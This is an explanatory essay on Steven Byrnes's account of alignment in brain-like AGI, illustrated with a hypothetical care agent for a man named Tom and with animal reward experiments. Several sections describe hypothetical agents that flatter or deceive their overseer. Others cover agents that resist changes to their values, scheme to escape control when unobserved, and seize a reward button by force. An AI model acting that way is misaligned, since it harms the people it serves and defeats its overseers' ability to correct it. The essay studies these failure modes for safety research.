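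In AI safety, "outer alignment" means that the reward function matches the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" means that learned value matches the reward function. Byrnes applies both terms to brain-like AGI in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introduction that he revised in January 2026. An agent with both kinds of alignment would try to do what its programmer intended, but he expects severe problems with each by default.

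### How each condition can fail

Tom's evening report is only a stand-in for how he is. The agent could raise its reward by flattering him, keeping bad news from him or making him afraid to complain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency for optimizing a measure of a goal to improve the measure at the expense of the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. Byrnes gives examples from software, including a program that learned to survive in Tetris by pausing the game forever.

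A cleverer agent would understand what the engineers meant, but it need not adopt their goal. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and still refuse to be corrected.

The agent may also lack the intended concept. Credit can go only to concepts the agent already has, and at the start of training it has none. It may learn to recognize Tom's smile long before it has any concept of his well-being. Because of blocking, credit would then stay with the smile unless the concept of well-being predicted the reward better.

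Even an agent that has the right concept may credit the wrong one for a reward. If Tom is cheerful because his daughter phoned while the agent was mopping, the agent may come to value mopping. The problem is harder when two concepts fit the rewards equally well. On ordinary days Tom says truthfully whether he is well, so the rewards don't distinguish "Tom is well" from "Tom says he is well".

Suppose the agent uses the learning rule from earlier sections. Each day it adds up the values of the concepts that apply, subtracts the total from the reward (1 or 0), and adjusts each of those values by a quarter of the difference. After many ordinary days both concepts are worth 0.5. Then Tom starts to hide his pain on some days to avoid worrying his daughter. The agent can see that he is in pain, but he still reports a good day. It expected 0.5 and gets 1, so the value of "Tom says he is well" rises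 to 0.625. On the next ordinary good day it expects 1.125 and gets 1, so both values fall slightly. The table shows the values as this pair of days repeats.

| Pairs of days | Value of "Tom is well" | Value of "Tom says he is well" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

At the start, the agent values a day when Tom is well and says so twice as much as a day when he says he is well but isn't. After twenty pairs, it values the first kind of day at 1.02 and the second at 0.96. If persuading Tom to say he was fine took less effort than helping him, the agent would persuade him. No step in the learning went wrong, since the new values predict the reward better than the old ones.

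An agent that starts out valuing the right thing may stop valuing it when its understanding changes. Byrnes uses "ontological crisis" for a change that forces an agent to rebuild part of its model of the world, as when a believer whose goal was to reach heaven loses their faith. Tom's agent might value doing what Tom wants while it thinks of him as having one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that he wants both to smoke and to quit, and that his wishes depend on who is in the room. Byrnes finds it unclear how the old goal would carry over. He adds that the crisis could come after years of good service, for example if an agent reads some philosophy, concludes that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above rocks.

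### The salt experiment as an installed goal

It is hard to prepare an agent for new situations, because by definition they are not in its training. Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, took the rats that approached the salt lever as evidence that such preparation is possible. In his terms, the genome had "installed" the goal of seeking salt when deprived of it before any of the rats had been deprived. An engineer would like to do the same, so that an agent that had never seen Tom collapse would still fetch help.

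The 2020 explanation was an early version of Byrnes's later model. In it, an innate circuit rewards the rat when it needs salt and is thinking about tasting it, and a forerunner of the thought assessors signals to the circuit when the rat is thinking this. After readers objected that just thinking about salt should not be rewarding, he suggested that the reward depends on changes in how strongly the rat expects salt. The rat would then lose as much reward by dropping the idea as it had gained by taking it up, much as in the shaping method that Dayan uses to explain liking.

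The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Byrnes's description was false in a very important way. Natural selection shaped rats only for reproductive fitness, yet rats have no concept of it. Instead, they have a mass of complicated machinery, some of which makes imagined salt attractive. Yudkowsky thinks this looks like a simple goal to us only because we share the machinery. If training an AGI resembles evolution, engineers who select for helpfulness could get an agent with no goal of being helpful.

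Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky was comparing the engineer with evolution, which tries out whole brains and keeps the ones that score well, while he himself was comparing the engineer with the genome, which lays down the innate circuits that steer a learning brain. He expects programmers to write an AGI's learning algorithm and its steering code directly, as people did with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On that view, the salt result suggests that such code can give a learner a goal in advance.

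The reply is sound if people do build AGI that way. If companies instead found their steering code by automatic search, the comparison with evolution would apply again. Part of Yudkowsky's objection also holds even under Byrnes's own assumptions. The genome installed a drive to seek salt, which the tongue detects directly, but no desire for reproductive fitness, which nothing in the body detects, even though such a desire would probably have helped. Tom's well-being is more like fitness than salt in this respect.

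Byrnes now advises people not to read the 2020 post, which he says contains many errors, and to read *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) instead. He keeps the basic idea but compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which the rats did not seem to be pursuing a goal. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever, but the others pressed it no more than they pulled the chain.

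Byrnes's idea that specific predictions, such as that of a salty taste, influence rodents for only a few seconds may explain the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to the dish and open a flap. In an earlier study by Balleine, rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever for food but rarely opened the flap.

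If Byrnes is right, innate circuits can install a goal in advance only for outcomes close at hand. He compares this to someone who must find a job before the person they love will date them. The hope of dating makes them willing to spell-check a cover letter, but spell-checking doesn't make their heart race. Tom's agent might likewise respond to his first fall without having been inclined to fit a handrail beforehand.

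### Updating learned value too little or too much

Learned value can fail because the agent has too little experience, as with the thirsty rats, or because it has learned the rewards too well, as with Tom's reports. Byrnes discusses both dangers in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). In his model, learning facts and learning what to want are separate processes. Learning from reward keeps bringing an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including any mistakes in it.

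An obvious remedy is to stop updating the agent's values at some point while letting it keep learning facts. If the engineers had done this before Tom began to hide his pain, half the value would have stayed attached to his being well.

When an agent's values are frozen, the result depends on the order in which the agent happened to learn things. Byrnes considers it a more serious problem that the agent's concepts keep changing after its values stop. A person who meets a strange new moral question can think about it from several angles and notice how each one feels. An agent with frozen values has no such reactions to consult. He argues that people overlook this because phrases like "human flourishing" partly mean "good" to us. When we ask whether some odd future counts as flourishing, we consult our own moral sense, which the agent lacks.

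Freezing also helps only if the agent learns the intended concept before it learns the loophole. Byrnes doubts that it usually would. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the other person's annoyance is immediately visible. *Physics of RL* gives another reason to worry about continued training. In its simple mathematical model, agents trained on more varied tasks are more likely to end up reasoning about the reward itself, even if such reasoning is rare at first. One toy model is weak evidence, but its result is consistent with the example of Tom.

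Engineers could instead insert a goal once the agent has learned enough. In 2023 Byrnes described a plan to find the concept of human flourishing inside a trained agent, set its value very high, and prevent later learning from weakening it or letting anything else rival it. In 2024 Seth Herd, who had worked on Leabra, the family of brain simulations that includes PVLV, made a related proposal that engineers let a system learn about the world first and then select its goals from what it knows. These approaches deal with the missing concept and with misplaced credit, because the engineers choose a concept the agent has already learned. They don't settle what the concept will come to mean in new situations, and Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about his own version.

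Byrnes is more hopeful about stopping updates selectively, as he thinks the brain does with compassion. Suppose a supernatural being offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, yet he wouldn't press it. An ordinary learner should gradually stop caring about people who are absent, because harming them never brings a punishment. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when innate circuits detect a real person by sight, sound or touch. The detector still responds when we think of someone, but it doesn't update then, so we keep our compassion for people who are absent. Tom's engineers could copy this by letting the agent revise its idea of Tom's distress only on days when a doctor had examined him.

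One reader replied to Byrnes's post that people lived beside slaves for centuries without much compassion, so much of morality must come from culture and reasoning. The reader also thought that an AGI might extend its values to new cases as people do, since language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes had already argued in the post that these questions are not unfamiliar to the models, because science fiction on the internet covers them. That is a fair answer about language models, but it does not address the point about slavery.

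### Changing the weights on several drives

Hunger and nausea change what an animal wants without new learning. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes proposed giving engineers similar control over an agent. A reward function usually adds up several components, such as one for Tom's health and one for his approval. The agent would learn a separate value for each component and combine them only when it compares plans. Engineers could then change the weight on any component at any time.

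The table shows two plans for a morning when Tom has physiotherapy, which he hates. In the last column, the engineers have cut the weight on his approval to 0.2.

| Plan | Health | Approval | Total with equal weights | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Tom to physiotherapy | +2 | −3 | −1 | +1.4 |
| Let Tom stay in his chair | −2 | +3 | +1 | −1.4 |

The agent's preference reverses at once, whereas an agent that stored only the totals would have kept the old preference until experience corrected it. Byrnes illustrates the delay by imagining an alien that removes someone's desire for admiration. The person would keep making jokes for a while, and might take months to stop watching the football that had helped them fit in with friends.

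A reader objected that an agent that plans ahead would change at once anyway, because it would foresee that the old outcomes no longer brought reward. This is true of a planner that can check imagined outcomes against the reward function, but the planner in Byrnes's model relies largely on learned value, which lags behind changes in reward. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain has separate values, much as Byrnes proposed for machines, and he has since concluded that the brain more or less works this way.

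Separate values would also let engineers see whether a plan appealed to the agent because of Tom's health or because of his approval. Byrnes estimates that keeping the values separate would take a few percent more computation. The old plans would still occur to the agent out of habit, but it would find them unattractive as soon as it considered them. However, the method can only rebalance existing drives. If the health component were based on what Tom says, no choice of weights would make the agent care about his health.

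The agent might also resist the change. It judges every plan by its present values, including a plan to let the engineers adjust its weights. With equal weights, it would foresee a future of resentful trips to physiotherapy and score each one at −1. Byrnes compares an AGI in this position to a man who is leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man would refuse because he wants the campaign to succeed.

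People can't refuse to become hungry, but they do interfere with their drives when they can. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks opioids. Software that could edit its own code would have far more ways to interfere with its drives. It could also avoid experiences that would change it, as people do when they never try cigarettes for fear of addiction.

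Byrnes treats an agent's resistance to having its desires changed as a very strong default, but not a certainty. Many people are glad that their desires have changed with age. An agent could also be "corrigible", meaning that it wants people to be able to correct it and switch it off. Timing would be delicate. A young agent would accept changes only because it was too weak to prevent them, and by the time it was strong enough to do so, it would have to want them.

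### The dispute over reward functions

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems will learn more from their own experience and less from human data. Rewards would come from measured results in the world and from users' feedback. People could correct a faulty reward function as they noticed problems, though Silver and Sutton accepted that this would not guarantee perfect alignment.

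Byrnes replied that any such reward can be exploited. An agent rewarded for good human feedback could force people to give it, and one rewarded for signs of happiness could alter people to show more of them. He accepts that correcting mistakes as they appear works well today. For example, when a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, researchers could change the reward and retrain it. But an agent that could foresee the correction might hide what it was doing.

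Byrnes makes a wider argument that applies to nearly every reward function in current use in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Such a function punishes only the lies that someone catches. Nobody can catch every lie, so the agent learns that it benefits from breaking rules unnoticed. Byrnes thinks this would lead to scheming, in which the agent acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control.

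Engineers could give the agent fake chances to misbehave and punish it for taking them. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times. If a riot killed the guards and left the gate open, the prisoner would not wait for the police. The punishments taught him which escape attempts fail, but they did not make him want to stay in prison.

A commenter named Rohin objected that training rewards an agent for results within a limited period, so seizing power should appeal to it only if the effort brings results within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond the period in which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. Rohin also objected that Byrnes was assuming schemers would be flawless while overseers would not, and said AI overseers only need to be good enough that the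 agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes accepted that good overseers might make the agent slower to start scheming, and rewrote part of his post.

In the example of Tom, suppose overseers notice nine in ten of the days when he hides his pain, and withhold the reward on those days. The average reward for a day of hidden pain falls to 0.1, and the values settle near 0.9 for "Tom is well" and 0.1 for "Tom says he is well". But if the agent can tell in advance which days nobody will check, it can learn a separate value for those days, when hidden pain still brings the full reward. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on the agent being able to predict when it is unobserved. That is plausible for a very capable agent but not certain, so Rohin had reason to say that "this might happen" would be a fairer conclusion than "this is doomed".

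Another commenter suggested reducing each estimated reward by a margin for uncertainty. An agent would then avoid strange plans until it found a safe way to learn more about them. This improves on a simple penalty for unfamiliar plans, which Byrnes says would also stop the agent from having new ideas. But it would not protect against a loophole the agent already knows, since Tom's agent, for example, would have plenty of evidence that his good reports bring reward.

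Byrnes thinks the solution is a reward that depends partly on the agent's thoughts, as he believes human social instincts do. *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes how people feel a small reward just from imagining that someone they admire would approve of them. Byrnes considers this a large part of pride, and it can make someone behave well when nobody is watching. A reader asked why an agent couldn't learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to fake good behaviour, and Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity also depends on an agent's thoughts, but he expects it to make an AGI more dangerous.

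There is some evidence that brains can compute rewards from internal information. An article in Asterisk describes young songbirds that memorize an adult's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. The reward thus depends on a learned memory and on the situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. This falls far short of explaining compassion, and the article says that Byrnes's account of social instincts is not fully worked out.

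In 2017, the Leabra researchers David Jilk, Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that although reasoning from human psychology is usually a mistake with AI, it is appropriate for a machine that imitates the brain. They suggested that basic drives towards social interaction may be essential for such a machine to develop its abilities, and could also make it friendlier to people. If they are right, some of what makes an AGI capable would also make it safer. Byrnes, by contrast, expects that a simple reward function could produce a very capable AGI that doesn't care about anyone.

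Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ways human-like drives could still fail. The AGI might care about the wrong set of beings. Its desires about the future might gradually override its honesty and helpfulness. Or these virtues might depend, in people, on a rough balance of power that would not exist between us and a far more capable AGI. Slavery gives some support to the last worry, since slave owners presumably had the same social instincts as everyone else.

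## When the agent would pursue the cues

Tom's agent came to value his cheerful reports above his health because the reports predicted its reward better. Animals can also pursue something that only predicts a reward, and some keep doing so even when this makes them lose the reward.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Suppose a lever slides out of the wall of a rat's cage for a few seconds, and food then drops into a cup elsewhere, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, run to the lever. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait. The sign-trackers treat the lever rather like the reward it predicts. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats licked and gnawed a lever that predicted food, but sniffed and pawed one that predicted pleasant electrical stimulation of the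 brain.

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats, one bred to be very active in unfamiliar places and the other to be inactive. A lever came out for eight seconds, and then a banana-flavoured pellet arrived. The active line became sign-trackers and the inactive line became goal-trackers. Both learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for each. But the lever itself was more attractive to the sign-trackers. They worked harder than the goal-trackers when poking their noses into a hole brought the lever out for two seconds without food.

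In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever in the nucleus accumbens grew over six days of training, while the response to the food shrank, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. In goal-trackers, the response to the food stayed strong, although they too had learned when food was coming. Rats that had not been selectively bred showed the same difference.

The researchers then gave rats flupenthixol, a dopamine blocker, before each of the first seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both lever approach and cup approach while it was active. In the eighth session, without the drug, the rats from the inactive line went to the cup as readily as undrugged rats of the same line. The rats from the active line still did not approach the lever, so they had not learned to sign-track.

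*Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* qualifies this result. In that study, learning to approach the food cup required D1 dopamine receptors, while learning to approach a lever required both D1 and D2 receptors. The evidence therefore suggests that sign-tracking depends much more on dopamine than goal-tracking does, but not that goal-tracking can occur without it.

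Expected reward also doesn't easily explain why rats are attracted to a cue that brings food only half the time, since an agent that chose the higher learned value would prefer a cue that always brings food. The uncertain cue may attract them because it keeps producing prediction errors. If the food is worth 1, the errors are +0.5 when it comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. Repeated surprises might sensitize the dopamine system, which would fit these rats' stronger response to amphetamine.

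### Pigeons that pecked away their food

A sign-tracking rat loses nothing by gnawing the lever, so researchers had to penalize approaching the cue to find out whether such behaviour would persist.

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds did not need to peck the key to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked it within 160 trials. The following year, Williams and Williams lit the key for six seconds on each trial, then gave the bird grain only if it had not pecked the key. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten birds trained under this rule from the start began pecking, and that nine persisted. Other birds, which had first been rewarded for pecking, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed.

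The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, although it did not stop them pecking. *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, by Schwartz and Williams, found this by comparing trials in which pecking cancelled the food with trials in which food came equally often regardless of pecking. Williams and Williams also added a second key that lit up at the same time and could be pecked without penalty. The birds moved most of their pecks to the harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys without signalling the change, the birds soon switched again.

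An agent that only computes expected reward should stop pecking. It keeps one value for pecking and another for holding back, and adjusts each after trying it. Pecking brings a reward of 0 and holding back brings 1, so the values approach those numbers. The light also gains value because food often follows it, but this doesn't affect the choice, since the light is on whichever action the agent takes.

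Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, showed how the pecking could persist. They assumed that a bird has an innate tendency to approach and peck anything that predicts food, and that the light's learned value adds directly to the strength of this tendency. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pull of the light counts compared with the learned values of the two actions:

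tendency to hold back = (1 − ω) × (value of holding back − value of pecking) − ω × value of the light

The probability of holding back is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × tendency))

where μ sets how consistently the bird follows its tendency. The value of the light is the average reward when it comes on, which in the long run equals the share of trials on which the bird holds back. With μ at 5, the equations settle at the following levels.

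| Weight on the light's pull (ω) | Share of trials on which the bird holds back and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

At 0.8, the bird still pecks on most trials, even though it has learned that pecking is worth nothing. When the bird pecks a lot, food rarely follows the light, so the light loses value and the bird pecks less. Each time it holds back, food follows the light and restores the pull. Even a bird that acted on the pull alone would therefore eat on about a quarter of the trials.

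*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) obtained the same result from a model that combines a planner with a learner that attaches values to objects. The planner predicts that pecking cancels the food, but the other learner still makes the key attractive. The model also reproduces the move to the harmless key. The planner values walking to either key equally, so the choice depends on which key is more attractive. The harmless key is more attractive because food always follows it.

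When Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar experiment, their pigeons pecked much less, about as often as expected of birds that no longer received food after the light. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that most of these birds were goal-trackers. Their model can produce either result, depending on how much weight it gives the cue's pull, but they set its parameters by hand. The procedures also differed, since a peck turned off the light only in the original experiment. The original finding is therefore good evidence that a cue's pull can outlast a penalty in some pigeons, but not that it does so in all of them.

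Dayan and colleagues suggest that evolution gave the pull a high weight because animals usually find food by approaching whatever predicts it. The pull can also speed learning when approach is the right response, but it causes problems when the innate response is the wrong one. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals to perform, found that some learned to drop an object down a chute for food and later could no longer let go of it. Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a maze to reach food while a light that had predicted food shone elsewhere. With a moderate weight, the light diverted only agents that started in certain places, but with a high weight it diverted agents that started almost anywhere.

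### Three causes of cue pursuit in a machine

An agent could pursue a cue for different reasons that lead to similar behavior but need different remedies. Suppose engineers reward Tom's agent whenever his blood pressure is healthy, and a green light on his monitor always comes on just before the reward.

The agent might feel a direct pull, as the pigeons seem to. It would go to the monitor whenever the light came on, even if Tom was calling from the next room and the agent predicted more reward for helping him. The learning described so far does not produce this pull by itself. An agent that adds up the values of the concepts that apply could solve the pigeons' problem by giving the light a value of +1 and pecking a value of −1. Pecking the lit key would then be worth 0, and waiting beside it would be worth 1. Engineers would have to build in the pull, perhaps to speed up learning or because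 they had copied the brain closely. They could remove the pull by setting ω to zero.

If credit assignment attached the value to the green light instead of Tom's blood pressure, the light would be the agent's actual goal. The agent would make sensible plans to turn it on, such as clipping the sensor to a healthy visitor. Lowering ω would not help, because the agent would be acting on its learned values. The engineers would need rewards that distinguished Tom's blood pressure from the light, or some way to change the goal directly. The pigeons probably did not have the lit key as a goal in this sense, since in the original experiment pecking the key turned its light off.

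A cue can also keep its value after it stops predicting the reward. If the engineers installed a new monitor, the agent might go on watching the old one. Ordinary learning would soon correct this. With a learning rate of 0.5, four unrewarded appearances of the light would reduce its value from 1 to about 0.06. But the value would last if the engineers had stopped updating the agent's values, or if the agent never saw the old light come on without a reward.

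Animals can also keep pursuing a cue after its reward loses value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that making the reward less valuable reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. However, sign-tracking doesn't always persist this way, since the rats in the salt experiment changed their response to a lever at once when their need for salt changed. To make an agent respond to such changes, a designer would have to make it look up what a cue now leads to instead of relying on a stored value.

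### The reward button

Engineers might attach value to a cue on purpose. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers a brain-like AGI whose reward function is connected to a physical button on a wall. After someone has pressed the button a few times, the agent wants them to press it again, and they can offer to press it in return for work. Byrnes calls this a "terrible plan", but he expects people to try it and wants to know how it would fail.

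The press is a cue in the same sense as the rat's lever. It comes just before the reward and is easy to notice, so it is a much easier target for credit assignment than an abstract goal such as being helpful. For the agent to pursue the press, Byrnes says, it should already understand the world well and be able to see the press, perhaps on a video feed. Other drives, such as curiosity, should be much weaker than the button's reward, or they should be switched off and the values they taught the agent erased. The agent also has to experience some presses, because just hearing about the button would not make it want them.

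Byrnes expects a few presses to be enough. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to become good at Go, but he thinks this is a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take during roadworks. They only have to learn from the meal what to want, because they already know how to make bookings and use buses. An agent that understood the world would only need to learn that a press was good. In the earlier example of the tone and food, four rewards gave the tone 94% of its final value.

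That figure depends on the learning rate, and animals can be slower. Most of Brown and Jenkins's pigeons first pecked the key between the 20th and 40th trials. But a pigeon has to discover that the light matters, whereas Byrnes's agent would already have the concept of someone pressing a button.

Byrnes also compares the button to an addictive drug, which is less convincing by itself, since most people who try heroin do not become addicted. Part of the reason may be that friends, jobs and other pleasures compete with the drug. Byrnes's agent would have few or no competing drives, so a few presses might well affect it more than a few doses affect most people.

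### What the agent would do for a press

Byrnes imagines giving the agent a bank account with $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. He would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants checked for crimes and other misconduct. He alone would decide what counted as misconduct, so the agent would have a reason to ask in advance. The agent would not need to care about his interests, or about money, as long as it trusted him to keep his promise. He admits that an agent able to make $1 billion by itself could probably also find a way to cheat him, and suggests a smaller task, such as writing a successful app.

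People could also ask the agent for a better way of aligning AGI and press the button if they liked the answer. Byrnes warns that the agent might produce a convincing but wrong plan, since experts already disagree about which plans would work, or that it might find it easier to trick someone into giving it control than to solve the problem. Having two copies debate the plan and pressing the button for the winner might expose some errors. But both copies would gain by getting hold of the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate against the people judging them.

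The agent would seek control of the button because work is only one way to get presses, and it is unreliable. People might break their promises, change their standards, or turn the agent off. By controlling the button, the agent could avoid all these risks. Byrnes thinks it might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. It would probably also want to remove anyone who could interfere. It would be dangerous because it was good at getting presses, unlike the pigeons, whose pull toward the cue made them bad at getting food.

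Byrnes quotes a possible safeguard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is to make later rewards count for very little. Suppose the first reward gives the agent 99% of all the value it can ever get, and the second gives 99% of what is left. If the agent cooperates, its risk of losing the first reward is below 1%, so it expects at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the total value from that reward alone. If it rebels, it has at least a 2% chance of failing. Assuming it loses every reward if it fails, it can expect at most 0.98 of the total value, so it should cooperate.

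The margin is tiny, and Bostrom pointed out the agent might not trust people to deliver the rewards. If it saw a 3% chance that they would fail to deliver the first one, cooperation could offer at most 0.97, and a rebellion with a 2% risk would look better. Byrnes adds that nobody now knows how to give an AI such a precise goal. Engineers could reward each successive press less, but the agent would act on what it had learned from those rewards, and that might not match the intended proportions. Bostrom's proposal also replaces the button with secret codes, which Byrnes considers only slightly more secure.

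One commenter thought that an agent seeking reward might still be safer than one with hidden long-term plans, particularly if it cared only about rewards within a short period. It would then have less reason to spend months preparing to seize the button. But Byrnes's version has no limit on how far ahead the agent's wants extend, and his billion-dollar task relies on the agent working for a button press more than a year away.

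### Hiding the button

Engineers could instead hide the button. In Byrnes's example, the agent writes an email and presses "send". The engineers pause the agent, read the email, score it, and restart the agent with the reward arriving immediately. The agent never sees anyone press a button or look pleased. To the agent, sending a good email would be satisfying, as swallowing food is to a hungry person.

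The button press would then no longer be an obvious thing for the agent to want. Another commenter compared this idea with Alex Turner's argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish could come to value that task. Such an agent might even avoid a reward button, because pressing it could change what it valued. Byrnes accepts that this can happen. He claims only that engineers can make an agent want button presses if they choose to, not that every agent trained by reward will want them.

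But with the button hidden, the scores still depend only on what the readers notice, so Byrnes expects the agent to scheme, as with other behaviorist reward functions, and to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there. The commenter suggested that an agent that had come to value its task might still value it after finding the button. That is possible, but hiding the button does nothing to ensure that the agent learns to value doing the task well.

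### Whether the want would stay on the button

Several commenters doubted that the agent would keep wanting button presses. One pointed out that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one. A more intelligent agent might regard its desire for presses as foreign and remove it, or come to want something only loosely related to the button.

Byrnes answered that people want to be rid of an addiction because it conflicts with their other drives. An agent whose other drives had been switched off would have no such conflict. If it came to want any red button to be pressed, it would get other red buttons pressed, receive no reward, and learn that only the real reward button mattered.

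The learning rule used for Tom's agent gives an idea of how quickly false buttons could lose most of their value to the agent. Suppose the agent starts with a value of 0.5 for "a red button is pressed" and 0.5 for "the real button is pressed", and both concepts apply to the real button. It then repeatedly experiences a press of a false button followed by a press of the real one. After ten such pairs, it values a press of a false button at 0.13 and a press of the real one at 0.96. This supports Byrnes's claim that the agent would not need many disappointments, provided that it keeps learning and that mistakes do little harm.

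Another commenter asked whether an agent that examined its own values would keep only its desire for presses, or also its desire for things that had helped it get them, such as gaining knowledge or seeing someone walk towards the button. Disappointment would correct these other desires more slowly than a desire for a false button, which never brings a reward. Someone walking towards the real button often does lead to a reward, so the sight would keep some value, as the pigeons' light did. The agent might therefore end up with several wants related to the button instead of one.

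Byrnes's answer also depends on the agent continuing to learn from the real reward function. He expects advanced agents to protect their current values, so an agent that wanted false buttons pressed might block the learning that would correct this, if it could. He assumes that security measures would stop it from altering itself, but accepts that they would eventually fail. Later learning also cannot undo every mistake. An escaped agent might kill the people who used to press the button, and only afterward find that its replacement buttons gave no reward and correct its values.

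## When the agent would pursue the signal itself

An agent that wants someone to press its reward button has to deal with people and locks in the outside world, but the signal that a press triggers is inside the agent. In AI safety, wireheading means obtaining that signal directly instead of achieving the outcomes the designers meant it to track. The word comes from experiments in which researchers put wires into the brains of rats, and later of people, and let them switch on the current themselves.

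### Rats and patients with electrodes

James Olds noticed that one of his rats kept returning to the part of an open field where its brain had been electrically stimulated. As *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts, the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current, and it worked energetically and persistently to do so. They never established exactly where the electrode was, though an X-ray image suggested its tip was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain.

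*Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will choose such stimulation over food and water. It also describes a priming effect, in which a rat works harder just after a strong dose of stimulation. A rat working for food works less hard after a large meal. Priming is easier to explain if the stimulation increases wanting than if it satisfies it.

Berridge notes that the electrodes rats worked for also made them start eating, drinking, mating or caring for young when they received the current without working for it. His experiment with Valenstein showed that the current did not make food taste better. The current could still have felt good in itself, which the taste reactivity test would not detect. Olds, who had called these sites pleasure centers, wrote in 1977 that it was still unknown whether a common pleasure lay behind them.

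People can describe what electrical brain stimulation feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains and gave some of them buttons that delivered the stimulation. One patient, known as B-19, pressed his about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying to change his sexual orientation, which doctors now recognize as unethical. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath reported that stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)".

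Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach point out that these are Heath's words, and that he never quoted B-19 as saying the current felt pleasant. The current made him want sex but did not replace it. They find a similar pattern in a woman whom Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. She pressed her button throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. The current gave her erotic feelings, but also extreme thirst and anxiety.

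Heath himself reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. But some patients did enjoy the stimulation. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the neuroscientist José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks and pressed one button far more than the others. The man said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious.

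More recent patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens usually could not tell whether the current was on. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008), who were treating depression, reported no liking effects. When they switched on the current, one man said he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again.

These cases show that a current can make people want things, including more current, while giving them little or no pleasure. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because there are few of them, the patients were ill, and many of the older descriptions come from the experimenters. People may also press for relief, since electrodes in some other parts of the brain ease severe pain.

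### Mice that work for dopamine

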